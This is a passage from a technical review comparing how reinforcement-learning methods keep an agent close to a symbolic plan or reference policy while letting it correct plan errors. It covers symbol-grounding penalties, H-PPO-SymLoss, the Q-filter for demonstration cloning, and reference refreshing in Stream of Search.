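This kind of penalty is always finite, even for a policy that never takes the plan's step, and it does not depend on which states the agent visits. However, the distance between parameters can be a poor guide to the difference in behavior. A softmax depends only on the differences between its weights, so adding 5 to all four weights for one symbol would leave every probability unchanged. The penalty would still be 50 (before multiplying by the coefficient), while a KL penalty would be zero.

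The penalty is also the same for parameters with different units. The written ranges together span only two units of position, from −1.2 to 0.8, so moving the center of "on the right side hill" by 1.3 units would put it on the opposite hill. Moving one planner weight by 1.3 incurs the same penalty, 0.85, but changes the odds of a step by a factor of only 3.7.

### The symbol that moved

In one experiment, Hiraoka and colleagues let the system adjust the grounding function while the planner's operators stayed fixed. They compared the hand-written system (Baseline) with versions refined without the penalty (NoPenalty) and with it (Proposed). Training lasted 2,000 epochs of 50 episodes, or 100,000 episodes. Both refined versions earned more reward than Baseline. The means in NoPenalty drifted away from their starting values, while those in Proposed stayed within a limited distance. The paper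 gives these values for Proposed:

| Symbol | Written range | Mean: start, refined | σ: start, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left side hill | −1.2 to −0.8 | −1.1, −1.1 | 0.3, 0.11 |
| Bottom of the hills | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| On the right side hill | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2, −0.39 | 0.4, 1.42 |
| At the top of the right side hill | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6, 0.46 | 0.1, 0.12 |

The means of two symbols stayed the same and a third moved slightly, but the mean of "on the right side hill" moved a long way, out of its hand-written range and almost to the edge of the range for the valley bottom. Hiraoka and colleagues explain that the written plan contains an unnecessary step, since the car can go straight from the bottom to the left side hill and gain enough speed there. They interpret the refined function as already classifying the center of the valley as the right side hill, so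 the car can skip the trip to the actual hill.

They also argue that the symbols remain interpretable, because their means are still in the right order from left to right. The penalty does seem to have secured that much. *Parameter Calculating Device, Parameter Calculating Method, and Recording Medium* (2021), a companion patent application, compares learning with and without the prior knowledge on the same task. Without it, the mean for the right side hill ended at −0.73, to the left of the valley bottom at −0.5. (The paper says that Baseline fails to keep the order as well, which cannot be true of the hand-written values. The patent application uses the name "Baseline" for the version that learns without prior knowledge, which may be where the mistake comes from.)

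But the order of four means is a weak test of whether the symbols have kept their meaning. In the refined system, the mean for the right side hill is 0.11 to the right of the mean for the valley bottom, down from 0.7. The paper's formulas and the values in the table give the effect on the labels. At position 0.1, in the middle of the written range for the right side hill, the probability that the system reports "on the right side hill" falls from 75 to 42 percent, and "bottom of the hills" becomes more likely, at 52 percent. Part of the fall comes from the increase in σ, without which the probability would have been 57 percent. Neither the penalty nor the paper's measure of parameter distance covers this increase. Hiraoka and colleagues assumed that the means mostly determine how the grounding function behaves.

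The reverse translation has changed even more. When the planner selects the right side hill, the target now falls to the left of the valley bottom 47 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. This suggests a slightly different explanation of how the system removed the needless step. At the valley bottom, the refined function still outputs "bottom of the hills" 78 percent of the time, so the planner usually still selects the right side hill. But this no longer moves the car far, because the average target is close to the car's current position.

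The paper prints the same sequence of four symbols before and after refinement, so a person would read the same plan. Plan fidelity, measured by the symbols, is perfect. The written plan still contains the error, although the car no longer acts on it. This is awkward for a decision-support tool, because somebody who read "go to the right side hill" and did so would make the needless trip that the system had learned to avoid. With the operators fixed, though, the learning algorithm could only correct the plan by changing what its symbols referred to.

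### The deleted operator

In the other experiment, the planner's weights could also change. Hiraoka and colleagues deleted the operator that leads from the right side hill to the left side hill, then tested whether learning would restore it. They compared the three remaining versions of the system, which refined nothing, only the planner, or the planner and the grounding function together. Refining the planner raised the reward, and refining both raised it further.

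The paper lists the planner's weights before and after refinement. Applying the softmax to them gives the probabilities in the last column:

| Step | Status in the domain model | Weight: start, refined | Probability: start, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side hill to left side hill | deleted | −1.3, 1.74 | 25%, 97% |
| Bottom to right side hill | written | −0.02, −0.98 | 55%, 14% |
| Bottom to left side hill | never written | −1.3, 0.85 | 15%, 86% |
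| Left side hill to top | written | −0.02, 2.5 | 55%, 98% |

The agent learned a strong preference for the deleted step, but the softmax had never ruled that step out. A classical planner with only the two remaining operators would find no route from the bottom to the top. In the softmax version, the deletion only makes the weights of the four options on the right side hill equal, so the car tries the missing step on a quarter of its decisions there. The symbols needed for the step already exist, and the controller can already carry it out. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can learn what to do where the plan provides no guidance, which is easier than learning to overcome bad guidance.

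The change at the bottom of the hills is better evidence of correction. The domain model's step there works but wastes time, and the refined planner is more likely to choose a step that nobody wrote down. This change also makes the restored operator less useful, since a car that goes left from the start has less need to be on the right-side hill.

The same weights show how differently the two kinds of penalty would measure what the planner learned. For each current symbol, the parameter penalty below is half the sum of the squared changes in its four weights, before multiplying by the coefficient. The KL divergence is of the refined probabilities from the starting ones.

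| Current symbol | Parameter penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| On the left side hill | 71.7 | 0.53 |
| Bottom of the hills | 43.2 | 1.30 |
| On the right side hill | 12.6 | 1.23 |

The left side hill has by far the largest parameter penalty and the smallest change in behavior. Most of the penalty comes from the weight for staying there, which fell from −1.3 to −11.71. This cut the probability of staying from 15 percent to almost zero, but a much smaller drop in the weight would have had nearly the same effect. The weight for the deleted step changed by only 3.04, for a penalty of 4.6, but this raised the step's probability from 25 to 97 percent.

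Hiraoka and colleagues report that too strong a penalty on the planner's weights made refinement worse in a preliminary experiment, so they used a small coefficient, whose value they do not give. This result fits the general trade-off between following a plan and correcting it, but the kind of penalty may be partly responsible. A parameter penalty strong enough to keep the planner's behavior near the written rules also resists changes to weights that hardly affect behavior.

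They defend the small coefficient by arguing that the planner's output stays interpretable as long as the symbols do, but the grounding experiment suggests that the symbols may not. They report the refined weights for the deleted-operator experiment but not the refined positions of the symbols, so it is unclear which part of the track the restored step starts from.

### Turning the weights back into rules

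Hiraoka and Onishi add a conversion back to rules, which are more useful to someone reading the domain model than large numbers in a table. The system keeps every pair of symbols whose weight is at or above a threshold, which is 0 in their example. Applied to the paper's refined weights, this produces four rules: from the bottom to the left side hill, from the right side hill to the left side hill, from the left side hill to the top, and from the top back to the right side hill. A planner that used these rules would send the car left and then to the top, so the needless step would also disappear from the written plan. This correction is better for a human reader than an unannounced change in what a symbol refers to.

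The rule that leads away from the top is useless, however, and the threshold is partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to all four weights for the bottom of the hills would not change the car's behavior, but it would raise the weight for going right from −0.98 to 0.02 and return the needless step to the rules. A threshold on the probabilities would avoid this.

Other systems make symbolic corrections from the start. Sarathy and colleagues describe early work by Gill in which an agent experiments to find missing operators, comparing the symbolic facts it observes with an operator's preconditions and effects. Such a method needs no threshold for deciding which numbers to turn into rules.

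### How far the evidence goes

Both experiments use one toy problem with four symbols, and the grounding function uses only the car's position. The rewards are shown as learning curves, without a table of final values, so it is hard to quantify how much the penalty reduced reward. Hiraoka and colleagues did not vary the coefficient systematically. They also did not run the deleted-operator experiment without the penalty, so the penalty's effect cannot be separated from that of the starting weights. They acknowledge that the framework cannot discover new symbols, so it could not have repaired the packing robot whose domain model lacked a predicate for fragility.

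Hiraoka and colleagues planned to move on to problems with high-dimensional states and operators with several preconditions. Tanaka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2018) had already tried a more realistic setting in *Toward Supporting Decision Making for Flood Control in a Hydroelectric Dam*. They used a simulator to train a hierarchical planner with symbol grounding to release water during floods. They wanted it to match skilled dam operators and propose actions that people could easily understand. The abstract describes the attempt but gives no results, and no later paper seems to test the parameter penalty on a task of this size.

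## Symbolic rules as the reference distribution in PPO (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026)

In the mountain car system, the penalty measured how far the planner's parameters had moved, which was a poor guide to how the behavior had changed. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) instead turn a few logical rules into a reference policy and add a term to the training loss that compares the agent's action probabilities with those of the reference policy. They call this method H-PPO-SymLoss.

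The method's rules come from experience with small versions of the tasks, not from a planner. The term it adds is also not a KL penalty, and how strongly that term holds the agent to a wrong rule depends on how noisy the agent's advantage estimates are.

### Rules from small tasks

One of the test environments is DoorKey, a grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, open the door of the same color and walk to a goal square. It sees only a 7 × 7 area and has five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up and toggle, which opens a door. One of the three rules for it is

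toggle(X) ← door(X), locked(X), carryingKey(Z), sameColor(X, Z)

If X is a locked door and the agent carries a key of the same color, the rule recommends toggling X, and the toggle action is "entailed" in that state. The other rules recommend picking up a key that matches a door, and going to the goal once the door is unlocked. "Go to the goal" is not one of the five actions, so it has to be translated into them. An earlier system with the same kind of rules, described in *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026), mapped it to left, right or forward, depending on where the target lies.

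Murari and colleagues say that the rules come from the agent's experience in the easiest version of each task, and they reuse the rules unchanged in harder versions. In their appendix, they credit the DoorKey rules to Hazra and De Raedt, and rules for a second environment, OfficeWorld, to Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. Veronese and colleagues say that the DoorKey rules come from a 5 × 5 grid with one key. Whichever account is right, the rules are incomplete for the harder tasks by design.

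Some gaps in the rules leave the agent without advice. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a white ball and must touch moving balls in a given color order. The rules cover "red, then green", but the harder tasks add "blue, then cyan" and "magenta, then yellow", for which no rules exist.

Other gaps in the rules produce wrong advice. In one OfficeWorld task, the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office, but the rules cover only coffee. They send the agent to get coffee and then straight to the office. If the agent hasn't collected the mail yet, this trip achieves nothing, and the rules keep recommending the office after it arrives. This is the same failure as the plan that keeps sending the delivery robot to a locked storeroom.

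### From rules to a reference policy

In each state, an action gets the weight η if the rules entail it and 1 − η otherwise, where η is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence in the rules. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives π_ref.

Suppose η = 0.9 and the rules entail one of the five actions in a DoorKey state. (This value is an illustration, since the paper's tables of settings do not list η.) The weights add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3, so the reference policy gives the entailed action a probability of 0.9/1.3 = 0.69 and each of the others 0.077. In the terms of the worked example, ε is about 0.31, which is heavy smoothing. If the rules entail two actions, each gets 0.43. If no rule applies, the reference is uniform and each action gets 0.2.

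Murari and colleagues keep η below 1 because a value of 1 would "introduce shielding", which allows only the entailed actions and leaves part of the action space unsearched. The formula would also fail in states where no rule applies, because every weight would be zero.

### PPO's clipped objective

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, π_old, and then makes several updates from the same batch. Without some limit, these repeated updates can change the policy so much that performance collapses. PPO measures the change for each sampled action by the ratio π(a | s)/π_old(a | s), which is 1 when the updates begin, and maximizes the average of

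min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A )

where A is the estimated advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Schulman and colleagues write ε for c and suggest 0.2.

If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that the objective is flat, so the sample no longer influences the policy. A sample with a negative advantage stops influencing the policy once its ratio is below 0.8. Clipping removes the gradient only when it would push the ratio further outside this range. If an action's ratio is above 1.2 and its advantage is negative, the gradient still lowers its probability.

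Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty toward π_old in place of clipping. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the best KL variant averaged 0.74. Neither version ties the agent to a particular behavior in the long run, because the latest policy replaces π_old before every new batch.

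### The same formula with the rules as reference

H-PPO-SymLoss keeps the ordinary PPO objective and adds a second copy, weighted by β, in which π_ref replaces π_old. The paper calls this weight Θ. The correction thresholds from the worked example do not apply to it.

The substitution changes what the formula does, because the ratio no longer starts at 1. Suppose the policy is still uniform, so each of the five actions has a probability of 0.2. For the entailed action, the ratio is 0.2/0.69 = 0.29, well below the clipping range. For each of the others it is 0.2/0.077 = 2.6, well above it. The effect on each action then depends on the sign of its advantage:

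| Action | Ratio | If its advantage is positive | If its advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 0.29 | the term raises its probability | no gradient |
| Not entailed | 2.6 | no gradient | the term lowers its probability |

The added term therefore reinforces experience that agrees with the rules and has no effect on experience that contradicts them. For example, the pickup rule in DoorKey, as written, omits a necessary condition, that the agent is facing the key. Unless the code that translates observations into facts adds this condition, the rule recommends picking up a key that is three cells away. That action does nothing, so its advantage is negative, while moving forward has a positive advantage. The added term has no gradient in either case. Only the ordinary PPO term can correct the effect of this plan error, but the added term does not oppose the correction.

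A KL penalty toward the same reference would oppose the correction. It would favor picking up over moving forward by β ln 9, or about 2.2β, however often picking up failed. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that clipping in ordinary PPO has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose weight varies from sample to sample. The weight is zero for most samples, and for those that clipping removes it is exactly enough to cancel the advantage. Their algebra still works with π_ref in the denominator, so the equivalent penalty can cancel a sample's effect but, unlike a penalty with fixed weight β, never pushes the policy toward the rules against the sample's advantage.

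The table describes a uniform policy, and the effects change as the policy changes. For the entailed action, the clipping range corresponds to probabilities between 55 and 83 percent. If the agent takes a bad entailed action more than 55 percent of the time, the added term helps reduce its probability to 55 percent, but only the ordinary term can reduce it further. For a good action that the rules do not entail, the added term helps raise the probability only until it reaches 9 percent.

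The sizes of the updates are less intuitive. In ordinary PPO, dividing by π_old corrects for the fact that the samples come from π_old. The samples for the added term also come from π_old, so dividing by π_ref only changes how much each action counts. At the uniform policy and β = 1, a success with the entailed action adds 0.29 times an ordinary update, while a failure with another action adds 2.6 times. When confidence in the rules rises to η = 0.99, these figures become 0.21 and 20.6, so greater confidence reduces the reward for following the rules successfully.

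### How noise turns the term into a pull toward the rules

The advantages so far have been exact, but PPO has to estimate them from samples. Suppose the agent in the pickup example has learned to move forward and now does so 95 percent of the time. The true advantage of moving forward is then close to zero, because that action makes up almost all of the policy's average. If the estimates are noisy, about half will be negative and half positive. These errors roughly cancel out in the ordinary term. In the added term, the positive estimates have no effect and the negative ones count 0.95/0.077 = 12 times as much as in an ordinary update (at β = 1), so on average the noise pushes the agent away from the correct action.

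The same thing happens whenever a probability is outside the clipping range around π_ref. Only negative estimates have an effect above the range, and only positive ones below it, so random errors pull the policy toward the reference from both sides. This is an inference from the formula, and Murari and colleagues did not test it. If it holds in practice, the term behaves like a penalty whose strength depends on how noisy the estimates are, and a designer who knows β and η still cannot tell which plan errors the agent will correct.

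It also suggests how the term can have an effect before the agent first reaches the goal. All three environments give a reward only for completing the task. Until the agent first does so, the advantage estimates reflect only errors in its value predictions. The paper's settings include advantage normalization, which rescales the estimates in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, so even small errors have as much influence as real differences. As a result, the policy drifts toward the entailed actions in states where the rules apply. Where no rule applies, it drifts toward the uniform distribution, which makes it harder for the agent to commit to anything it learns there.

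### Biasing the sampled actions

Murari and colleagues also propose H-PPO-Product, which uses the same rules to change how the agent picks actions during training. It multiplies the probability of each action the rules entail by 1 + λb and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The confidence λ is at most 1, and the strength b shrinks as training progresses.

Even at full strength, this only doubles an entailed action's odds. With a uniform policy and one entailed action out of five, the probability rises from 20 to 33 percent. But if the rules are right ten times in a row, the agent is about (0.333/0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 165 times as likely to complete the sequence by chance, which is useful when the only reward comes at the end. H-PPO-SymLoss affects exploration only indirectly, through policy updates.

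The bias also makes the agent more likely to follow a wrong rule, such as the one that sends it to the office without the mail. But the agent still tries the other actions, and the rules add no term to the loss.

### Results on three environments

The experiments compare both methods with plain PPO and with a baseline that uses a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a task's subgoals. The baseline gives a bonus for progress and a small one for each entailed action. Murari and colleagues tuned PPO's main settings only on the smallest tasks and reused them on the larger ones, changing only the episode length and the number of parallel environments. Both methods reduced the influence of the rules to zero during training.

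| Task | H-PPO-SymLoss | H-PPO-Product | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8, 2 or 4 keys | high return, but slower | high return, fastest | reward machine stays at zero with 4 keys |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16, 4 keys | not near-optimal | near-optimal | not near-optimal |
| OfficeWorld, coffee and mail | highest return, slow start | fast start, levels off just above 0.65 | reward machine below SymLoss |
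| OfficeWorld, rooms A, B and C in order | highest return, slow start | fast start, lower final return | reward machine below SymLoss |
| WaterWorld, two color sequences | below plain PPO | highest return, close to 0.6 | reward machine above plain PPO |
| WaterWorld, three color sequences | not effective | the only method to reach higher returns | low returns |

All the methods learned the easiest versions of DoorKey and WaterWorld. They also reached similar final performance on the simpler OfficeWorld tasks, where H-PPO-SymLoss again started slowly.

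The coffee-and-mail task is the best test of whether the agent can overcome a wrong rule. H-PPO-SymLoss achieved the highest return there even though its rules send an agent without the mail to the office. This fits the analysis for exact advantages, in which the added term doesn't stop training from making a bad entailed action less likely. An agent can also avoid the error by collecting the mail first, after which the same rules recommend good actions. The learning curves don't show whether the agent learned to override the rule or to collect the mail first. The three-room task provides little evidence about correction because its rules cover all three rooms.

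In WaterWorld with two color sequences, H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO, which had no rules. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the paper's methods achieve "consistently faster learning and higher return at convergence than PPO", even when the rules are imperfect. Murari and colleagues suggest that changing the loss early in training may constrain exploration too much, and they conclude that H-PPO-SymLoss is better at consolidating successes than at finding them.

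The drift toward a uniform policy could be part of the reason. Once the agent has touched red and green, no rule applies, and it has to learn the blue and cyan steps while the added term discourages it from favoring any one action. The rules may also do harm earlier, because they ignore the other colors. On a direct course to the red ball, the agent can hit a cyan one too early, which the task requires it to avoid. An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the added term only in states where no rule applies.

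The comparison with PPO is also limited in the other tasks. Using the same settings for every task tests whether the rules reduce the designer's need for tuning, which was one of the aims. But it doesn't show how much of the advantage on the harder tasks would remain if PPO were tuned for them.

### Constant and decaying weights

For H-PPO-SymLoss, Murari and colleagues compared constant weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with a weight that falls linearly from 1 to 0. High constant weights often suppressed exploration early on and led to worse final policies. Low constant weights allowed more exploration, but the rules then did less to stabilize the final policy. The decaying weight performed best across the three environments.

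The rate of decay is unclear from the formula. It subtracts 0.4 times the time step from the starting value, which would bring the weight to zero after three steps. In the earlier system by Veronese and colleagues, the corresponding number is the fraction of training after which the decay ends. If 0.4 has the same meaning here, the rules have no weight in the loss for the last 60 percent of training, which is 60 million of the 100 million time steps in the largest DoorKey task.

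*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already varied the weight during training. It adds a behavior-cloning penalty toward a teacher policy and lets the penalty's weight change from one update to the next. The student collects its own experience and can visit states that the teacher never does. Its goal is to maximize its own reward, and the paper states that the student need not converge to the teacher's policy.

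The related methods sometimes did better when the rules kept some influence. With H-PPO-Product, stopping the decay at a strength of 0.2 or 0.4 tended to help on the largest DoorKey grids, the three-room task and the hardest WaterWorld task, though it could slightly reduce the return on the easiest OfficeWorld task. Most of the differences were small, and the main experiments used a final strength of zero.

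The earlier system of Veronese and colleagues also kept some influence from the rules until the end of training. It builds on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one, but acts at random with a probability that falls during training. Random actions favor those entailed by the rules with a confidence of 0.8, which gives one entailed action out of five a probability of 0.5. When the agent chooses by value, it multiplies the values by a factor that is larger for entailed actions. At the start of training the factors are 1.8 and 1.2, so another action needs a value 50 percent higher to be chosen. This only works if values are positive. With the delivery robot's values of −4 and −3, the factor would count against the plan. In DoorKey, the probability of acting at random stopped falling at 0.3, where another action still needed a value 17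 percent higher. The system outperformed plain DQN and a reward-machine baseline on the harder tasks. Lowering the final probability and ending the decay sooner made the results significantly worse, while too high a final probability made the policy unstable. A confidence of 0.5 or less, or close to 1, also reduced performance. Because the same probability controls both random exploration and the influence of the rules, the test of its decay cannot show which of the two the agent needed.

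### What decay means for plan fidelity

Once the weight reaches zero, the H-PPO-SymLoss objective no longer contains the rules. The agent maximizes reward, with the usual small bonus for randomness, and the objective does not preserve earlier behavior if another action earns more reward. This helps correct errors in the plan, since the objective favors even very small improvements. But it would also stop discouraging the agent from entering a restricted area that a rule had kept it out of, unless the reward penalized entry.

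The rules can still affect the final policy indirectly, because they influence which experience the agent collects, and a policy-gradient method may settle on different solutions from different starting points. Murari and colleagues attribute the high returns in OfficeWorld to the rules' strong influence on the final policy. With a decaying weight, any such influence has to come from early training, when the weight is still large, and nothing in the objective maintains it afterwards. If two routes have the same reward, the agent may stay on the one the rules recommended or drift to the other, whereas a constant KL penalty would preserve the reference policy's odds between them.

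A constant weight on the added term would not guarantee that the agent follows the rules either. If the advantage estimates were exact, the agent could abandon a rule without penalty. If they were noisy, the pull toward the rules would weaken as the estimates improved.

A designer who wants to know whether the trained agent follows the rules therefore has to measure this separately, because the experiments report only returns, which do not show how often the agent took an action the rules entail. In a summary of her doctoral research, *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, Veronese (2026) writes that the field lacks principled methods for evaluating how faithfully symbolic rules describe a neural policy's behavior. She plans to develop measures of how often the two agree, how many states the rules cover and how consistent the agreement is across states. If the plan contains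 errors, such a measure would also have to separate the states where a rule is right from those where it is wrong, because an agent that has learned to fetch the mail before going to the office should disagree with the rules in the states where they are wrong.

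## Imitating a planner's output and then improving on it

The rules in H-PPO-SymLoss give a probability for every action in any state the agent reaches, whereas a recorded plan lists only the actions taken along one path. An agent can still imitate recorded plans and then use reward to improve on them, as in two older experiments. One penalizes a robot for departing from recorded actions, except where the robot's own choice appears to be better. The other trains a language model on records of symbolic search and then uses that model as the reference policy.

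### Stacking blocks with a cloning penalty

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using demonstrations from a person who steered the arm in virtual reality. The researchers kept 100 demonstrations of stacking six blocks and rejected more than half of the recordings because the tower fell when the person let go of a block. The 100 they kept still include mistakes such as dropped blocks, so they resemble a plan with needless steps. A symbolic planner could supply the same kind of state-action pairs without any change to the method.

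The arm's actions are continuous. At each step, three numbers set the gripper's position and one sets the distance between its fingers. The learning algorithm trains two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q(s, a) and an actor that outputs one action for each state. Training changes the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. The cloning penalty is the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. For a policy with normally distributed actions and a fixed variance, this equals −log π(a_plan | s) up to a scale factor and a constant. The actor maximizes

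average of Q(s, π(s)) − β × average of ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where the second average covers 128 recorded steps (sᵢ, aᵢ) in each batch. The paper uses two weights, 0.001 for the value term and 1/128 for the sum of the squared distances, which together amount to β = 1,000. This is a strong penalty. If each action component ranges from −1 to 1, an error of 0.1 in one component costs 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. In the paper's simpler tasks, that is as much as the arm loses by leaving a block out of place for ten time steps.

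With continuous actions, the actor can correct part of a person's error. Suppose the person moved the gripper by 0.4, the best movement is 0.6, and the value of other movements falls off as k(a − 0.6)². The best penalized action is then (0.6k + 0.4β)/(k + β), so the actor keeps a fraction β/(k + β) of the person's error. If k = β, it moves the gripper by 0.5. Nair and colleagues warn that this form of the penalty stops the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations.

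### The Q-filter

Their remedy is to apply the penalty to a recorded step only if

Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

that is, only if the critic rates the recorded action above the actor's own. They call this the Q-filter. In the gripper example, an actor that starts at 0 is further from the best movement than the person was, so the penalty pulls it toward 0.4. Once it gets there, the filter removes the penalty and the critic can lead it the rest of the way to 0.6.

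The filter sets the penalty's weight to β in some recorded states and zero in others, and the weight in a given state can change whenever the critic or the actor changes. For the delivery robot, an accurate critic would reduce the correction threshold under cloning from 2β to zero, because the penalty would disappear as soon as corridor B looked faster. A designer could then use a large β without making small plan errors permanent. However, the filter, like a decaying weight, does not keep the robot out of a restricted area if the reward does not penalize entering it.

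### Results with and without the penalty

Nair and colleagues used two rewards for stacking. The arm receives the sparse reward only when every block is in place, while the step reward rises with each block it places correctly. Some runs also used resets, which start some training episodes from a state in the middle of a demonstration. For each method, the table gives the median over runs of the best success rate.

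| Task | Penalty with Q-filter | Penalty, Q-filter and resets | Cloning only | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse reward | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, sparse reward | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 blocks, sparse reward | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step reward | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step reward | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step reward | 4% | 32% | – | – |

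Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded, even with two blocks. The results for taller towers are less certain because they come from two runs for four and five blocks and one run for six.

A separate test removed the cloning penalty but left the demonstrations in the memory the networks learn from. With three blocks, learning took about twice as long. On the longer tasks, the agent never succeeded. With four blocks, it learned to place one more block and then stopped. Nair and colleagues explain that another attempt could knock over a correctly placed block and lose reward, so stopping was safer. The penalty therefore both sped up learning and kept the agent going when the next step seemed too risky.

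The penalty can also matter long after the agent has learned the basics. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, used human demonstrations to train an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. With a cloning penalty throughout, the average reward over training was 262. Without it, the average was −106, although results varied widely among the three runs. The agent without the penalty did about as well for the first few hundred thousand steps and then deteriorated, with several collapses. Skipping pretraining hardly mattered in the long run (253). Murari and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results when the influence of their incomplete rules decayed to zero.

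### When the critic is wrong

The Q-filter depends on the critic's estimates, which are least reliable at the start of training. If they are essentially random, the critic will favor the recorded action in about half of the states, and the average penalty will be about half as strong. With β = 1,000, the halved penalty is still large, which may be why the method learns at all. The column for cloning followed by reinforcement learning shows what can happen without the penalty. According to Nair and colleagues, the untrained critic destroyed the pretrained actor within the first epoch. Training the critic on stored data beforehand did not help, because the critic also needed experience from the current policy.

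Later in training, the problem shifts to states that the agent rarely visits. The critic is used to compare the recorded action with the actor's own. It trains on recorded actions in every batch, but it has data on the actor's action in a recorded state only if the arm has reached a similar state itself, which seldom happens near the top of a six-block tower. Resetting the arm to such states raised the success rate with six blocks from 4 to 32 percent. But resets also inflate the critic's estimates, and they lowered the success rate with three blocks.

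Wrongly keeping the penalty is harder to correct than wrongly dropping it. Suppose all the delivery robot's recorded trips go through corridor A, which takes four minutes. If corridor B is faster but the critic estimates five minutes for it, the filter keeps the penalty, and the robot stays in A and can discover the mistake only through random exploration. If B really takes five minutes but the critic estimates three, the filter drops the penalty and the robot tries B. It loses some time, but the trips correct the estimate. An actor that maximizes the critic's estimates will tend to find actions that the critic overrates, so wrongly dropping the penalty is probably the more common mistake.

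Even with an accurate critic, the filter can wrongly reject a step in a longer plan. The critic's estimate assumes that the current policy chooses every action after the recorded one. Lifting the fifth block is useful if the policy can then place it, but a policy that places blocks poorly is likely to knock over the tower. The critic then correctly rates the lift below doing nothing, and the filter removes the penalty where the agent needs practice.

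The experiments are consistent with this concern but do not confirm it. With three blocks, removing the filter slowed learning, but on the longer tasks the filter's effect was mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the step reward made the agent less dependent on the demonstrations, so flaws in the demonstrations did less harm. Poor value estimates high in the tower would also explain the result. Recording how often the filter is active at each height, and how often it is right, would help distinguish the two explanations.

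### A language model trained on search traces

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used records from symbolic search on the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target 18, one solution is 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

The training data consists of 500,000 traces generated by 12 search strategies based on breadth-first and depth-first search. Each strategy uses a simple rule to guess which partial results are promising, such as how close the remaining numbers are to the target or to one of its factors, and ignores branches that look poor. The traces record the search as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier branches. Only 57 percent of them reach the target.

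This differs from a plan based on an incomplete domain model, because the searches do arithmetic correctly but fail by not exploring the branch that contains the solution. The reference policy also covers the search itself, not just the steps of the final solution. It gives a probability for each next token of the trace, and so for each choice of what to explore.

A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these traces, solved 51.3 percent of problems with new inputs. A model whose 500,000 training examples were all optimal solutions solved 25.7 percent. The first model apparently learned something from the failed searches about recovering from mistakes.

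### The tuning objective

Gandhi and colleagues then tuned the model with a reward for solving the problem in a short trace. They used Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), a method from Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. It starts from the closed form in the worked example, with the advantage A(s, a) in place of Q(s, a). Taking logarithms, and assuming that the normalizing constant Z is close to 1, gives a target for each sampled token. APA minimizes the squared distance from that target:

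( log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) − A(s, a)/β )²

The model trained on traces is the initial reference policy, π_ref. Gandhi and colleagues set β, which both papers call λ, to 2.0. A token with an advantage of 1 should then become about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely as under the reference, and a token with no advantage should keep its probability.

The penalty limits how far the policy can improve on the reference. If a whole trace is treated as one decision, with a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure, the penalty lets the odds of solving a problem grow by a factor of 1.65. A success rate of 50 percent under the reference would rise to 62 percent, and a rate of 1 percent would rise only to 1.6 percent.

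### Refreshing the reference

Accuracy on the validation problems stopped improving after about 4,000 training steps. Gandhi and colleagues then copied the current policy into π_ref and continued training. They did this three times, each after progress had stalled, and saw no further improvement after the third. They describe the refresh as a way to reduce the weight on staying close to the reference, and found it more stable than lowering β on a schedule.

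The closed form makes the connection exact for a single decision with fixed values. Each round multiplies the odds by exp(Δ/β), so after n rounds they are

( ε / (1 − ε) ) exp(nΔ/β)

which is the result of one round with a weight of β/n. The original reference and three refreshes make four rounds, equivalent to β = 0.5 in the Countdown experiment. A problem that the reference solves 1 percent of the time could then reach about 7 percent.

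For the delivery robot at β = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the better corridor gets only 39 percent of the trips in the first round, so the robot still usually follows the plan's mistake. One refresh raises this to 89 percent and a second to 99 percent. With enough refreshes, the policy comes to favor the better option however small its advantage in value, provided that the plan-derived reference gave that option some probability.

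Refreshing the reference when progress stalls also makes fidelity to the plan hard to control. The designer chooses β, but the number of stalls determines how far the policy can move from the plan. The KL divergence from the latest reference can be small even when the policy is far from the plan, so monitoring fidelity requires keeping the original reference and measuring the divergence from it.

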